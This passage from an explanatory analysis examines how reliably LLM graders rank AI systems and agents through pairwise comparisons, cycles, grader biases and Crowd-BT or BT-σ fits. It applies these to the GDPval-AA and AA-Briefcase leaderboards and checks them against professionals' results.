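In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang extend this argument to a whole ranking. They assume that each verdict is right with probability ½ + p, independently of the others, and settle each pair of systems by majority vote. With n systems, the number of tasks needed to get every pair in the right order is roughly

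4 log n / log(1 / (1 − 4p²)).

For 20 systems and a grader that is right 60% of the time, this gives about 290 tasks. For 40 systems, the number rises only to about 360. With a grader that is right 70% of the time, 20 systems need about 70 tasks. Real graders are right less often when two systems are close, so separating neighbours in the ranking takes more tasks than these figures.

Errors that favour one system don't average out. Suppose experts would prefer A on 55% of tasks, but the grader is biased towards B's formatting, which lowers A's expected win rate to 45%. Adding tasks would then make the wrong ranking more likely. A would still finish ahead by luck about 8% of the time with 200 tasks, but almost never with 2,000.

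Some grader errors don't change the ranking. A grader that is equally unreliable about every system pulls all the win rates toward 50% without reordering them. A fixed bonus for the first slot would also leave the ranking unchanged if every system always came first against the same baseline. But Anand found that the bonus varied between systems. Coming first raised a system's win rate by 8.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and a maximum of 25.

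Showing each pair in both orders removes this effect but not a grader's other preferences for particular systems. Anand estimated that, with one grader and both orders, two systems' win rates must differ by 10.1 points to be clearly distinguishable over 500 tasks, and by 9.8 points over 805. Anand's formula still gives 9.2 points with unlimited tasks, but adding a second grader lowers the figure for 805 tasks to 7.1.

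This is consistent with the high reliability that Anand found for pairwise verdicts, because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%. A grader can rank systems across such a wide range very well and still be unable to tell apart those next to each other in the ranking.

### Rankings made without the answer key

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whole rankings on five benchmarks with answer keys. For multiple-choice questions, they used versions without the options, so models had to write out their answers. The grader, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, saw two answers to a question and had to choose the one it thought more likely to be correct. It had no answer key and couldn't call a tie.

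Remeli and Hardt collected between 5,000 and 115,000 verdicts per benchmark and turned them into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry fit. The last column shows how many pairs of models this ranking put in the opposite order from a ranking by accuracy.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Questions | Models | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult, many subjects | 492 | 12 | 6% |
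| GPQA Diamond | Graduate level | 126 | 10 | 8.9% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,318 | 27 | 7.4% |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 4,583 | 13 | 7.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 500 | 11 | 20% |

On the first four benchmarks, the rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.9. For GSM8K and BBH, the researchers collected only 20–30% of the possible comparisons, and the rankings were about as accurate as rankings made from all of them.

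SimpleQA was much harder for the grader, which answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly itself, but it still put 80% of the model pairs in the right order. When the same grader marked each answer as correct or incorrect instead, 38.2% of the pairs were out of order.

The advantage of comparing depended on the grader. The next table gives the SimpleQA results as Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match.

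| Grader | Its own accuracy | Ranking from pairs | Ranking from direct marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

The 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b comes from the paper's appendix and corresponds to 22% of pairs out of order, while the main text gives 20%. Pairwise comparison worked better than direct marks for three of the four weak graders, but Phi-4's pairwise ranking was still not much better than a random order. The strong grader, o3, did better with direct marks. Across all five benchmarks, the two methods were about equal on average for the three OpenAI graders.

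Phi-4 failed at direct marking because it usually marked "I don't know" as wrong, while the reference ranking counted only the questions a model had attempted. This lowered the rank of models that give that answer, such as Claude.

Gemma was also a poor marker, accepting 91.3% of attempted answers as correct. But it rejected 7.6–21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models and only 1.2–2.2% of those from the three most accurate. Its marks were therefore of little use for judging single answers, but they still put the models in roughly the right order. An evaluator without the answer key couldn't have known that Gemma's direct marks would rank the models roughly correctly and Phi-4's wouldn't.

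Remeli and Hardt made the task somewhat easier by removing models until the rest all differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. They checked the effect on GSM8K, where this step had removed the largest share of models. Restoring them increased the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

### When both answers are right or both are wrong

In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. A ranking can still be correct if those verdicts don't favor the weaker system too often.

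Suppose A answers 70% of questions correctly and B 50%, independently. A alone is right on 35% of questions and B alone on 15%. If the grader picks the correct answer 80% of the time on these questions, they give A

0.35 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 31%

of all comparisons. If the two systems split the remaining half evenly, A's total is 56%. But if B's style wins 65% of that half, A gets only 31% + 17.5% = 48.5% and falls behind a less accurate system.

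In Remeli and Hardt's data, by contrast, the more accurate model tended to win these pairs. Rankings based only on pairs where both answers were right or both wrong had an average tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. Using only pairs with exactly one correct answer cut the errors by about half, to 3.4% of model pairs on GSM8K and 3.8% on BBH.

Part of the explanation is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model keeps writing after its final answer. It may repeat the last sentence many times, or invent another question and answer that too. The researchers detected echo in 65% of the BBH answers, ranging from none of GPT-4o's to 97.8% of those by the tiny Qwen3 0.6B.

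A test of whether echo affected the verdicts used 500 BBH pairs in which neither answer contained echo and both were right or both were wrong. The question and answer were appended three more times to one side, and o3 graded the pairs. Answer A won 65% of the original comparisons, 29% when it had the repeated text and 81% when answer B did. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

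The grader's bias against repeated text improved the ranking because weaker models repeated themselves more. It would not help rank agents that all finish their reports cleanly.

Remeli and Hardt added terms to the fit for length, formatting, and answers from the grader's own model family. This improved the rankings only slightly, and only on some benchmarks. The graders may still have had these biases, but the biases rarely changed which model ranked higher.

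### From exam questions to long deliverables

Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusions to tasks with known answers and leave open whether those conclusions hold for open-ended work. The argument about independent errors doesn't require an answer key, so it applies equally to slide decks and legal memos. But it assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to which system did the work, and that is harder to ensure for long deliverables.

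If only one of two answers to an exam question is correct, that can settle the comparison, and the experiment with repeated text suggests that presentation then has little effect on the grader's choice. Two 30-page market reports may each contain some errors and some good analysis, so nothing settles the comparison. Most comparisons of such reports are probably like the pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, where presentation had a large effect. Each system also presents its work in a consistent way, so the effect won't average out over tasks.

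The models in the study also differed widely in accuracy, from 4.4% to 53.8% on SimpleQA, while the agents at the top of a leaderboard may differ by only a few points. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models that developers had tuned to win comparisons.

Specialist work may be harder to rank too. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) ranked search systems using a language model's relevance judgments and compared the rankings with those based on human judgments. On the study's main measure of search quality, the rank correlation was at least 0.91 on three data sets. On a fourth, about COVID-19 research, where specialists had judged the documents, it was 0.64 to 0.82 across the measures. The study used relevance labels rather than pairwise verdicts, and only one data set had specialist judgments. A direct test for agents would need experts to rank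 many systems on the same deliverables.

### How a baseline can reverse two systems

Even accurate verdicts can produce a misleading ranking if a single score can't describe each system. Suppose A beats a fixed baseline 60% of the time, B beats it 55% of the time, and B wins 58% of direct comparisons with A. A leaderboard based on the baseline results puts A first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those results imply that A's odds against B are (0.60/0.40) / (0.55/0.45) = 1.23, so A should win 55% of their direct comparisons.

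This could happen if A writes much better spreadsheet formulas than the baseline, while B writes formulas as good as A's and clearer notes but sometimes leaves out a sheet that the baseline includes.

If the evaluators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, about 26 Elo points ahead of A. If they use only the comparisons against the baseline, A leads by 36 points. B beats A and both beat the baseline, so the results don't form a cycle, but they violate the stricter assumption that the sizes of the gaps are consistent.

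A grader can also produce a full cycle without making a mistake. Suppose it compares three stage plots, A, B and C, on accuracy, layout and completeness, and prefers whichever plot in a pair is better on at least two of these criteria. If the order from best to worst is A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for layout and C, A, B for completeness, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Cycles can come from random errors as well. If three pieces of work have a true order and a grader is right about each pair with probability p, independently, the chance of a cycle is

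p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

This is 9% for a grader that is right 90% of the time and 25% for one that tosses a coin.

### Cycles in AlpacaEval

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, which normally compares every system with one baseline. They compared 20 models with one another, using GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as graders. The graders judged each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

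Their first measure is the share of tasks on which three models' answers form a cycle:

| The three models | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First well ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First two close, third well behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's cycle rates were not far below the 25% expected from coin tosses, and they hardly depended on how far apart the compared models were. GPT-4 Turbo's cycles were most common among similar models. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles have long been known to be common among nearly equal alternatives.

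Counting cycles ignores how strong the preferences are. A grader that prefers A to B and B to C might give A a 49% chance against C or no chance at all, and both count as one cycle. Xu and colleagues' second measure therefore uses the grader's probabilities. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict each pair's result from the other two, then calculates how far the grader's preference is from that prediction. By this measure too, GPT-4 Turbo was most inconsistent when all three models were close.

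Position bias was one cause of the cycles. They were more common on tasks where swapping the order changed at least one of the three preferences. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this happened on over 96% of tasks. With GPT-4 Turbo, averaging both orders instead of using one random order reduced the number of cycles by 17–44%. Some cycles remained even when every preference stayed the same after the swap, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the grader's own inconsistent reasoning. The grader could also have switched between criteria, as in the stage plot example.

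Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. A checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles. Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties increased both. A separate study, *Back to Blackwell* (2026), found that judging each checklist item separately reduced cycles but didn't eliminate them. It also points out that a cycle may involve only the weaker answers, in which case one answer can still beat all the others.

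Xu and colleagues' two graders are now old, but newer graders also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's tests on long-form answers, 12.2% of Llama 4's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), earlier studies consistently find more cycles with weaker graders, but report cycles separately from the ranking's accuracy.

### The case for comparing all systems

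When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all the tasks, the cycles between whole models disappeared, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were level with GPT-4o's in direct comparison, so both models should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of those comparisons and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of places. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because models with nearly equal win rates can change places by chance. With Llama 3 70B as the baseline, for example, GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% and GPT-4 Turbo had 67%.

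Comparing all the models with one another and fitting a Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes. The next table shows how many of the 190 model pairs were in a different order from Chatbot Arena's, calculated from the reported correlations.

| Method | No length adjustment | Length adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| All models compared | 30 | 13 |

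Comparing all the models with each other corrected four or five pairs, while adjusting for length corrected 17 or 18. The fixed baseline therefore caused less disagreement than the grader's preference for long answers. Using all pairs still matters when systems are close together, because a few reversals can change which one ranks first.

It also requires more comparisons. Adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 takes 20 comparisons per task instead of one. Xu and colleagues propose choosing opponents much as in a binary search. The new system is first compared with one opponent, and the result determines whether the next should be stronger or weaker. This takes four or five opponents instead of 20, and in their tests the resulting rankings matched Chatbot Arena's almost as well as those from comparing every pair.

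### Filtering out inconsistent tasks

If cycles come from unreliable verdicts, evaluators might get a better ranking by leaving out the tasks with the most cycles. Huang, Sun and Yang tested this in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. A comparison graph for a task has a point for each system and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, so a cycle is a loop of arrows.

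The researchers used the 80 MT-Bench questions and four rewordings of each, which gave 400 graphs of 20 models per grader. They counted the loops of three or four models in each graph. With both GPT-5 and the smaller open grader M-Prometheus 14B, graphs with more loops tended to give rankings further from Arena's. The researchers then kept the 25 graphs with the fewest loops out of the 50 in each of eight subject categories.

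This raised the average rank correlation with Arena's ranking from about 0.86 to 0.89 for GPT-5 and from 0.83 to 0.86 for M-Prometheus. The filtered rankings were better in five of the eight categories with each grader. In the humanities they were worse, possibly because different models really are better at different questions there.

Filtering can't detect a consistent bias. A grader that always picks the longer report never produces a cycle, because length puts all reports in a single order. Its graphs would pass the filter, but the ranking would still be wrong. Leaving out tasks also changes what the benchmark measures, especially if the tasks with many cycles are the ones where the best systems perform similarly.

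### Broad groups and exact ranks

A ranking can also change when evaluators compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them separately. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) examined systems that search documents and answer questions from what they find. GPT-5.1 had scored 12 versions of such a system on how much of each answer the documents supported. Two language models then compared 123 pairs of answers, giving 246 verdicts.

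Of these, 195 (79.3%) were ties. The rank correlation between the pairwise ranking and the score-based ranking was −0.36. With only 12 versions, unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time, so the two rankings were probably unrelated rather than opposed. The graders agreed with each other on 92.7% of the pairs, which suggests they weren't calling ties at random.

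Levy and colleagues made this test hard on purpose by mostly choosing pairs with nearly equal scores. They conclude that broad tiers of systems stay the same under both methods, though exact ranks don't. The 123 pairs can't confirm this for their main tiers, which the sample didn't cover, but one broad pattern still held. The table groups the 12 versions by how they check their work.

| Method of checking | Average score, larger experiment | Average place from pairs |
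|---|---|---|
| Draft several answers and verify them | 0.811 | 3.7 |
| Reflect on the answer | 0.760 | 5.6 |
| Grade the retrieved documents | 0.692 | 9.8 |

Both methods put the three groups in the same order, but they order the individual versions differently. Evaluators with results like these can publish the groups without ranking the versions within each group.

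## Observation of leaderboards that rank agents

Public leaderboards rank hundreds of systems, many of them nearly equal. Artificial Analysis runs two such leaderboards for agents, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. The company adds new systems while also changing the graders, pairings and rating scale, whereas an experiment would vary one factor at a time. But anyone can compare the published ratings with their margins of error, with the ratings on another leaderboard and, for a few systems, with results against human professionals.

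### How GDPval-AA produces a rating

GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks from OpenAI's GDPval, but it compares AI systems with one another and uses language models as graders. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, v2.1.

Each system does every task once. All the language models work in the same open-source agent software, Stirrup, where they can run shell commands and code, search the web and fetch pages. Models that can process images also get a tool for viewing them. An agent has up to 250 turns, each made up of one message and its tool calls. It then hands in its files, or gives up and states a reason. Sharing this software makes the models easier to compare, but they may do better or worse in their own companies' products.

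Next, software extracts the text from documents, slides and spreadsheets and converts the files to images, so that the grader can judge both content and layout. The grader receives the request, the reference files and the two submissions, labelled A and B at random, and decides which responds better to the task.

This preparation determines which faults a grader can find. A grader can detect numbers typed in place of spreadsheet formulas only if the extracted text includes the formulas, and Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether it does. The company's legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, has a similar problem with edited contracts. Its rubric graders receive the tracked changes, but a separate check for invented facts uses the text with all changes accepted, which omits any clause the agent deleted.

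For each comparison, Artificial Analysis draws one grader from a panel of three: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. All tasks with audio or video files go to Gemini, which can process them directly. No other grader is therefore available to offset any bias in Gemini's grading of those tasks.

Drawing one grader per comparison makes good use of a limited budget. Suppose evaluators can pay for 900 verdicts. If three graders judge the same 300 pairs and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the 900 verdicts give only about as much information as 450 independent ones. Spreading the verdicts over 900 different pairs gives more information about the systems but less about the graders, because evaluators don't see how often graders disagree about the same work.

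### Choosing which systems meet

Comparing every pair of systems on every task isn't practical. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had at least 290 entries on 3 June 2026. Comparing each pair of 290 systems once per task would take about 9.2 million verdicts.

Artificial Analysis chooses pairs in two stages. It first compares a new system with a varied set of others, balancing the tasks and graders, to get a rough rating. It then compares the system mostly with those that have similar ratings.

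Close contests are more informative because their results are harder to predict. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first system wins. The product is 0.25 for equal systems and 0.083 when one is rated 400 points higher, so a comparison between equal systems gives about three times as much information.

When a leaderboard pairs systems of similar strength, each system ends up winning roughly half its later comparisons. Its raw win rate is then a poor measure of its quality, and the ranking depends on the statistical model fitted to the results. Position and appearance also decide a grader's verdict most often when the contest is close, and showing the submissions in random order doesn't make the individual verdicts more accurate.

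Artificial Analysis fits the ratings to the verdicts by maximum likelihood. Its methodology describes the model in two ways, as a Bradley–Terry fit with ties counted as half-wins and as Crowd-BT, which extends Bradley–Terry with a parameter for grader quality. The list of changes in v2.1 names Crowd-BT, so the Bradley–Terry description may be left over from v2.

The 95% intervals come from a sandwich estimator, which uses the actual scatter of the verdicts around the model's predictions and so doesn't require the model to be exactly right. The estimator can also account for related verdicts on the same task if evaluators group the verdicts by task. Artificial Analysis doesn't say in its methodology whether it does this.

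### Three versions of one leaderboard

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the first version of GDPval-AA used a single grader, Gemini 3 Pro, to decide wins, losses and ties. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that grader with a panel, more than doubled the turn limit and moved the zero point of the scale.

| | First version | v2 | v2.1 |
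|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Gemini 3 Pro | Rotating panel | One of three, drawn per comparison |
| Turn limit | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Fixed point of the scale | GPT-5.1 without reasoning = 1000 | Human work = 1000 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash = 1600 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 1638 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 1531 | – |

Claude Opus 4.8 lost 252 points in the change to v2 and GPT-5.5 lost 238. Almost all of this came from the new fixed point, which moves every rating by the same amount. The gap between the two models fell by only 14 points, from 121 to 107, which lowered Claude Opus 4.8's expected win rate against GPT-5.5 from 66.7% to 64.9%. Each rating in the first version had a margin of error of over 30 points, so the 14-point change could easily be chance.

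This gap stayed about the same with a different set of graders and a longer turn limit. That is some evidence that Claude's lead did not depend on Gemini 3 Pro's preferences as a grader, although the two changes could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. There was also no sign that Gemini 3 Pro had graded its own work to the top of the leaderboard, as it ranked 85th on Artificial Analysis' June leaderboard, with a rating of 1184.

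Ratings also moved between these changes. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had 1428 points in the article on the first version's launch and 1467 in June. On v2, Claude Fable 5 started at 1818 and had fallen to about 1756 in July, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *GDPval-AA v2*. The models hadn't changed, but their ratings now also reflected new opponents and new verdicts. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) improved how it sampled pairs and reset the scale to make ratings more stable as it adds models.

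Comparing ratings across versions can be very misleading. Claude Opus 5 had 1861 points on v2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, but 1730 on v2.1 in late November. The leader on v2.1 had 1866 points, 136 more than Claude Opus 5, and would be expected to beat it 69% of the time. Comparing the leader's rating with Claude Opus 5's v2 rating instead would show a gap of only 5 points, which might suggest that agents had hardly improved since the summer.

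The human fixed point in v2 was easier to understand, since a rating above 1000 meant that graders preferred the system's work to a professional's. But it became a poor reference for the best systems. A system with 1818 points should beat the human work 99% of the time, so evaluators learn almost nothing from another win. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is closer in strength to those systems, but its 1600 points have no meaning outside the leaderboard.

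### What the November leaderboard can show

The top of Artificial Analysis' GDPval-AA leaderboard on 26 November 2026 looked like this:

| Place | System | Rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1866 | ±26 |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1857 | ±25 |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1838 | ±23 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | 1836 | ±22 |
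| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1830 | ±27 |
| 7 | Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |
| 8 | Muse Wonder (max) | 1770 | ±23 |

The labels "max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons before it acts. Claude Opus 5.5 is 9 points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−9/400)) = 51.3%.

Measuring a win rate to within 1.3 points would take about 5,700 independent comparisons. But each system did each of the 220 tasks once, so these two systems have only 220 pairs of deliverables to compare. Comparisons with third systems add some indirect evidence.

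The margins of error also leave the order uncertain. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin for the difference is √(26² + 25²) = 36 points, four times the lead. The true margin may be somewhat smaller, because both ratings depend on the same fixed point and so share part of their error, but it would have to be far smaller to establish an order.

By this calculation, the leader is clearly ahead of seventh place but not of second to sixth. With margins like these, chance alone would typically put the best and worst of six equally good systems about 32 points apart, and the actual gap between first and sixth is 36. The order within this group may therefore be almost entirely luck, and luck has probably helped whichever system is first.

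Among the top 15 entries, only one of the 14 neighbouring pairs, Qwen4 Max and Muse Wonder, has a gap larger than its margin. Of all 105 pairs, 64 have a gap larger than their margin, although some only just exceed it and, with so many pairs, a few would do so by chance. The leaderboard therefore supports dividing the entries into two groups, places 1 to 7 and 8 to 15, much better than it supports individual ranks.

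The reasoning setting matters more than the order of the top models. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 points higher at "max" (1830) than at "xhigh" (1753). A customer who runs a highly ranked model at a cheaper setting may get work typical of the second group.

### AA-Briefcase

The second leaderboard combines pairwise verdicts with a rubric. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced it in June with 91 tasks written by experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey. The tasks come from four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks. An agent may have to build a financial model or a board presentation from hundreds of files, including emails, meeting transcripts and Slack messages that contradict one another. It has no internet access, and the tasks are private, so developers can't train on them.

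Artificial Analysis assesses each deliverable in three ways. A model grader marks it as passing or failing each criterion in the rubric. Deliverables are also compared in pairs on how deep and well supported their analysis is, and on how professional they look. To put the rubric results on the same Elo scale as these two comparisons, Artificial Analysis creates artificial matches in which the deliverable with the better rubric result wins. The headline rating combines all three assessments.

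At the launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined rating and the highest rubric pass rate, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half the criteria. These figures are from June and newer systems do better, but they show that the best system on a leaderboard may still produce faulty work on most tasks.

Much of what the rubric shows is lost in the combined rating, where a persuasive analysis or attractive slides can make up for failed criteria. Harvey LAB-AA is stricter and scores a task zero if the agent's legal documents contain even one serious invented claim about the case, however many criteria they pass. Artificial Analysis adopted this rule after studies by the legal AI company Harvey, in which experts often chose between two thorough answers based on such invented claims.

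Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* showed the following ratings on 3 December 2026, here next to the November ratings from GDPval-AA:

| System | AA-Briefcase (place) | GDPval-AA (place) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1811 (1) | 1838 (4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1796 (2) | 1866 (1) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1781 (3) | 1830 (6) |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1729 (7) | 1857 (2) |
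| Qwen4 Max | 1685 (9) | 1809 (7) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1672 (12) | 1856 (3) |

The two scales have different fixed points, so only the gaps within each column are meaningful. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA and 124 points behind on AA-Briefcase. Kimi may be weaker at long projects with messy files, or at meeting the rubric's criteria. Developers may also have tuned some systems on GDPval's public tasks. We can't tell from the ratings alone which of these explanations is right. In September, Artificial Analysis gave private test sets more weight in its overall index of model ability, to make it harder for companies to game the results.

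The margins on AA-Briefcase are only about 10 points, which makes the margin for the difference between two systems about 14 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 15-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 just exceeds that. But the margins look too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of 91 tasks. They could include it only if the standard deviation of a system's expected score against equal opponents were about seven percentage points or less across tasks. The scores of an agent that builds good financial models but poor design mock-ups would vary by much more. The margins probably reflect mainly the large number of checks and verdicts, and a different set of 91 tasks could reverse the top two.

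### Giving graders a quality parameter

Both leaderboards now use Crowd-BT, a model that researchers developed in 2013 for judgements by paid workers on the internet. It allows for verdicts that go against the true difference in strength. If a and b are the two systems' strengths and q is the grader's quality,

P(grader prefers A) = q × a/(a + b) + (1 − q) × b/(a + b).

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when q is 1 and a coin toss when q is 0.5. If A is four times as strong as B, a perfect grader would pick A's work 80% of the time. A grader with q = 0.9 would pick it 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, the same rate as a grader that judges like the perfect one in 80% of cases and tosses a coin in the other 20%.

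Artificial Analysis estimates the quality parameter from past verdicts, separately for analysis and presentation on AA-Briefcase. The artificial rubric matches don't need an estimate, because comparing two rubric results involves no judgement. But the model graders that checked the individual criteria may have made mistakes, and the fit treats any mistaken results as certain.

Allowing for grader errors spreads the ratings out, especially when one system is much stronger. If system A wins 55% of the verdicts, its lead is 35 points under the Bradley–Terry model and 44 points under Crowd-BT with a grader quality of 0.9. If A wins 85%, the leads are 301 and 470 points. According to Artificial Analysis, the new fit changed the ratings but largely kept the order.

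Crowd-BT estimates each grader's quality from how well the graders' own verdicts fit a single ranking, so a consistently biased grader can get a high estimate. It needs no expert verdicts, unlike the correction for a grader's error rates described earlier.

### Estimating reliability without human labels

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, proposed another way to estimate graders' reliability from comparisons alone. Their method, BT-σ, uses the probabilities that a grader assigns to the two possible winners instead of only its final choice. Each grader gets a number σ that describes how strongly it responds to differences in quality:

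odds that the grader prefers A = (a/b)^(1/σ).

If A is four times as strong as B, a grader with a σ of 1 gives odds of 4 to 1 in A's favor. A grader with a σ of 2 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of preferring A. A simple average of the two graders would treat the weaker preference as evidence that A and B are close in strength. BT-σ estimates all the strengths and σ values together, so it can instead attribute the weaker preference to a less discriminating grader, if that grader also gives weak preferences on other pairs.

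The two models make different assumptions about how graders fail. The table compares them at a quality of 0.9 and a σ of 1.25, settings that make the models nearly identical for close contests.

| A's lead in Elo points | Perfect grader prefers A | Crowd-BT | BT-σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| 200 | 76% | 71% | 72% |
| 400 | 91% | 83% | 86% |
| 800 | 99% | 89% | 98% |

Under Crowd-BT, a grader makes occasional mistakes however obvious the answer is, perhaps because a file failed to open, whereas under BT-σ it has trouble only with close contests. Evaluators therefore need some lopsided comparisons to tell which model fits their graders, but a leaderboard that mostly pairs systems with similar ratings produces few of them.

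Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ on three sets of machine-written texts with human scores. One set has 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, scored on four aspects, including coherence. BT-σ consistently came closer to the human scores than averaging the graders' judgments did. The graders it identified as reliable tended to produce fewer cycles.

This is good evidence that consistency helps identify better graders of short texts. Consistency would be less useful if most graders on a panel shared a fault. For example, if two of three graders favoured polished spreadsheets, a method based on agreement might give the least weight to the one that checked the formulas.

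### What a panel can cancel

A panel of graders from rival companies mainly protects against self-preference. If every grader favours its own company's systems by the same amount, these preferences cancel out between companies on the panel. For example, when Claude is compared with GPT, the Anthropic grader favours Claude, the OpenAI grader favours GPT and the Google grader favours neither.

The graders' biases don't cancel out when only one of the two companies being compared has a grader on the panel. In the programming sessions that Podivilov and colleagues studied, changing from a GPT grader to a Claude grader shifted the results between the two companies' agents by about 14 percentage points, or seven per grader if both were equally biased. With a bias of that size, Claude would gain seven points against Kimi when the Anthropic grader judged and nothing otherwise, for an average gain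 of 2.3 points, or about 16 on the Elo scale.

Claude Opus 5.5 led Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro by only 9 and 10 points in November. Neither Meta, which makes Muse, nor Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has a model on the panel. A modest self-preference could therefore explain Claude's first place, though there is no direct evidence of it on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis tested a similar panel for self-preference on Harvey LAB-AA and found very little, but those graders checked rubric criteria instead of choosing between two pieces of work. A system from outside the panel may also benefit if its developers trained it on a panel member's output.

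Averaging the verdicts of several graders doesn't cancel preferences they all share. Suppose a grader's individual taste typically moves a system's win rate by six points up or down, and a taste common to all language models typically moves it by four. If these effects are independent, the typical total error is √(6² + 4²) = 7.2 points with one grader and √(6²/3 + 4²) = 5.3 points with three. Even with a hundred graders, it would be about four points.

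Graders can share preferences that come from similar training, and they can also share an error caused by how the evaluators prepared the files. If the conversion to images cuts off a table, all three graders will receive a report with a missing table and rate it worse.

### Checking the ratings against professionals' work

A leaderboard's order can stay the same as its operators add tasks, change graders and collect more verdicts, yet still differ from experts' preferences. OpenAI has published GDPval's expert results for some of the models that GDPval-AA ranks, which allows a rough check. The third column below shows OpenAI's figures converted to the Elo scale. The leads in that column are upper limits because OpenAI's figures count every tie as a win.

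| Model | Wins or ties against professionals | Lead over professionals, at most | GDPval-AA, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 300 | 1769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 275 | 1674 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 244 | 1753 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 125 | 1314 |

The ratings in the last column are from the first version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Both methods rank GPT-5.5 first and Gemini 3.1 Pro last, but they rank GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 differently. The gap between first and last is 455 points on the leaderboard, compared with about 175 with the other method.

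The same thing happened when v2 set the rating of human work at 1000. GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 implied that it would score 95.5% against professionals' work, with each tie counted as half a win. OpenAI's figure was 84.9%, even with ties counted as full wins.

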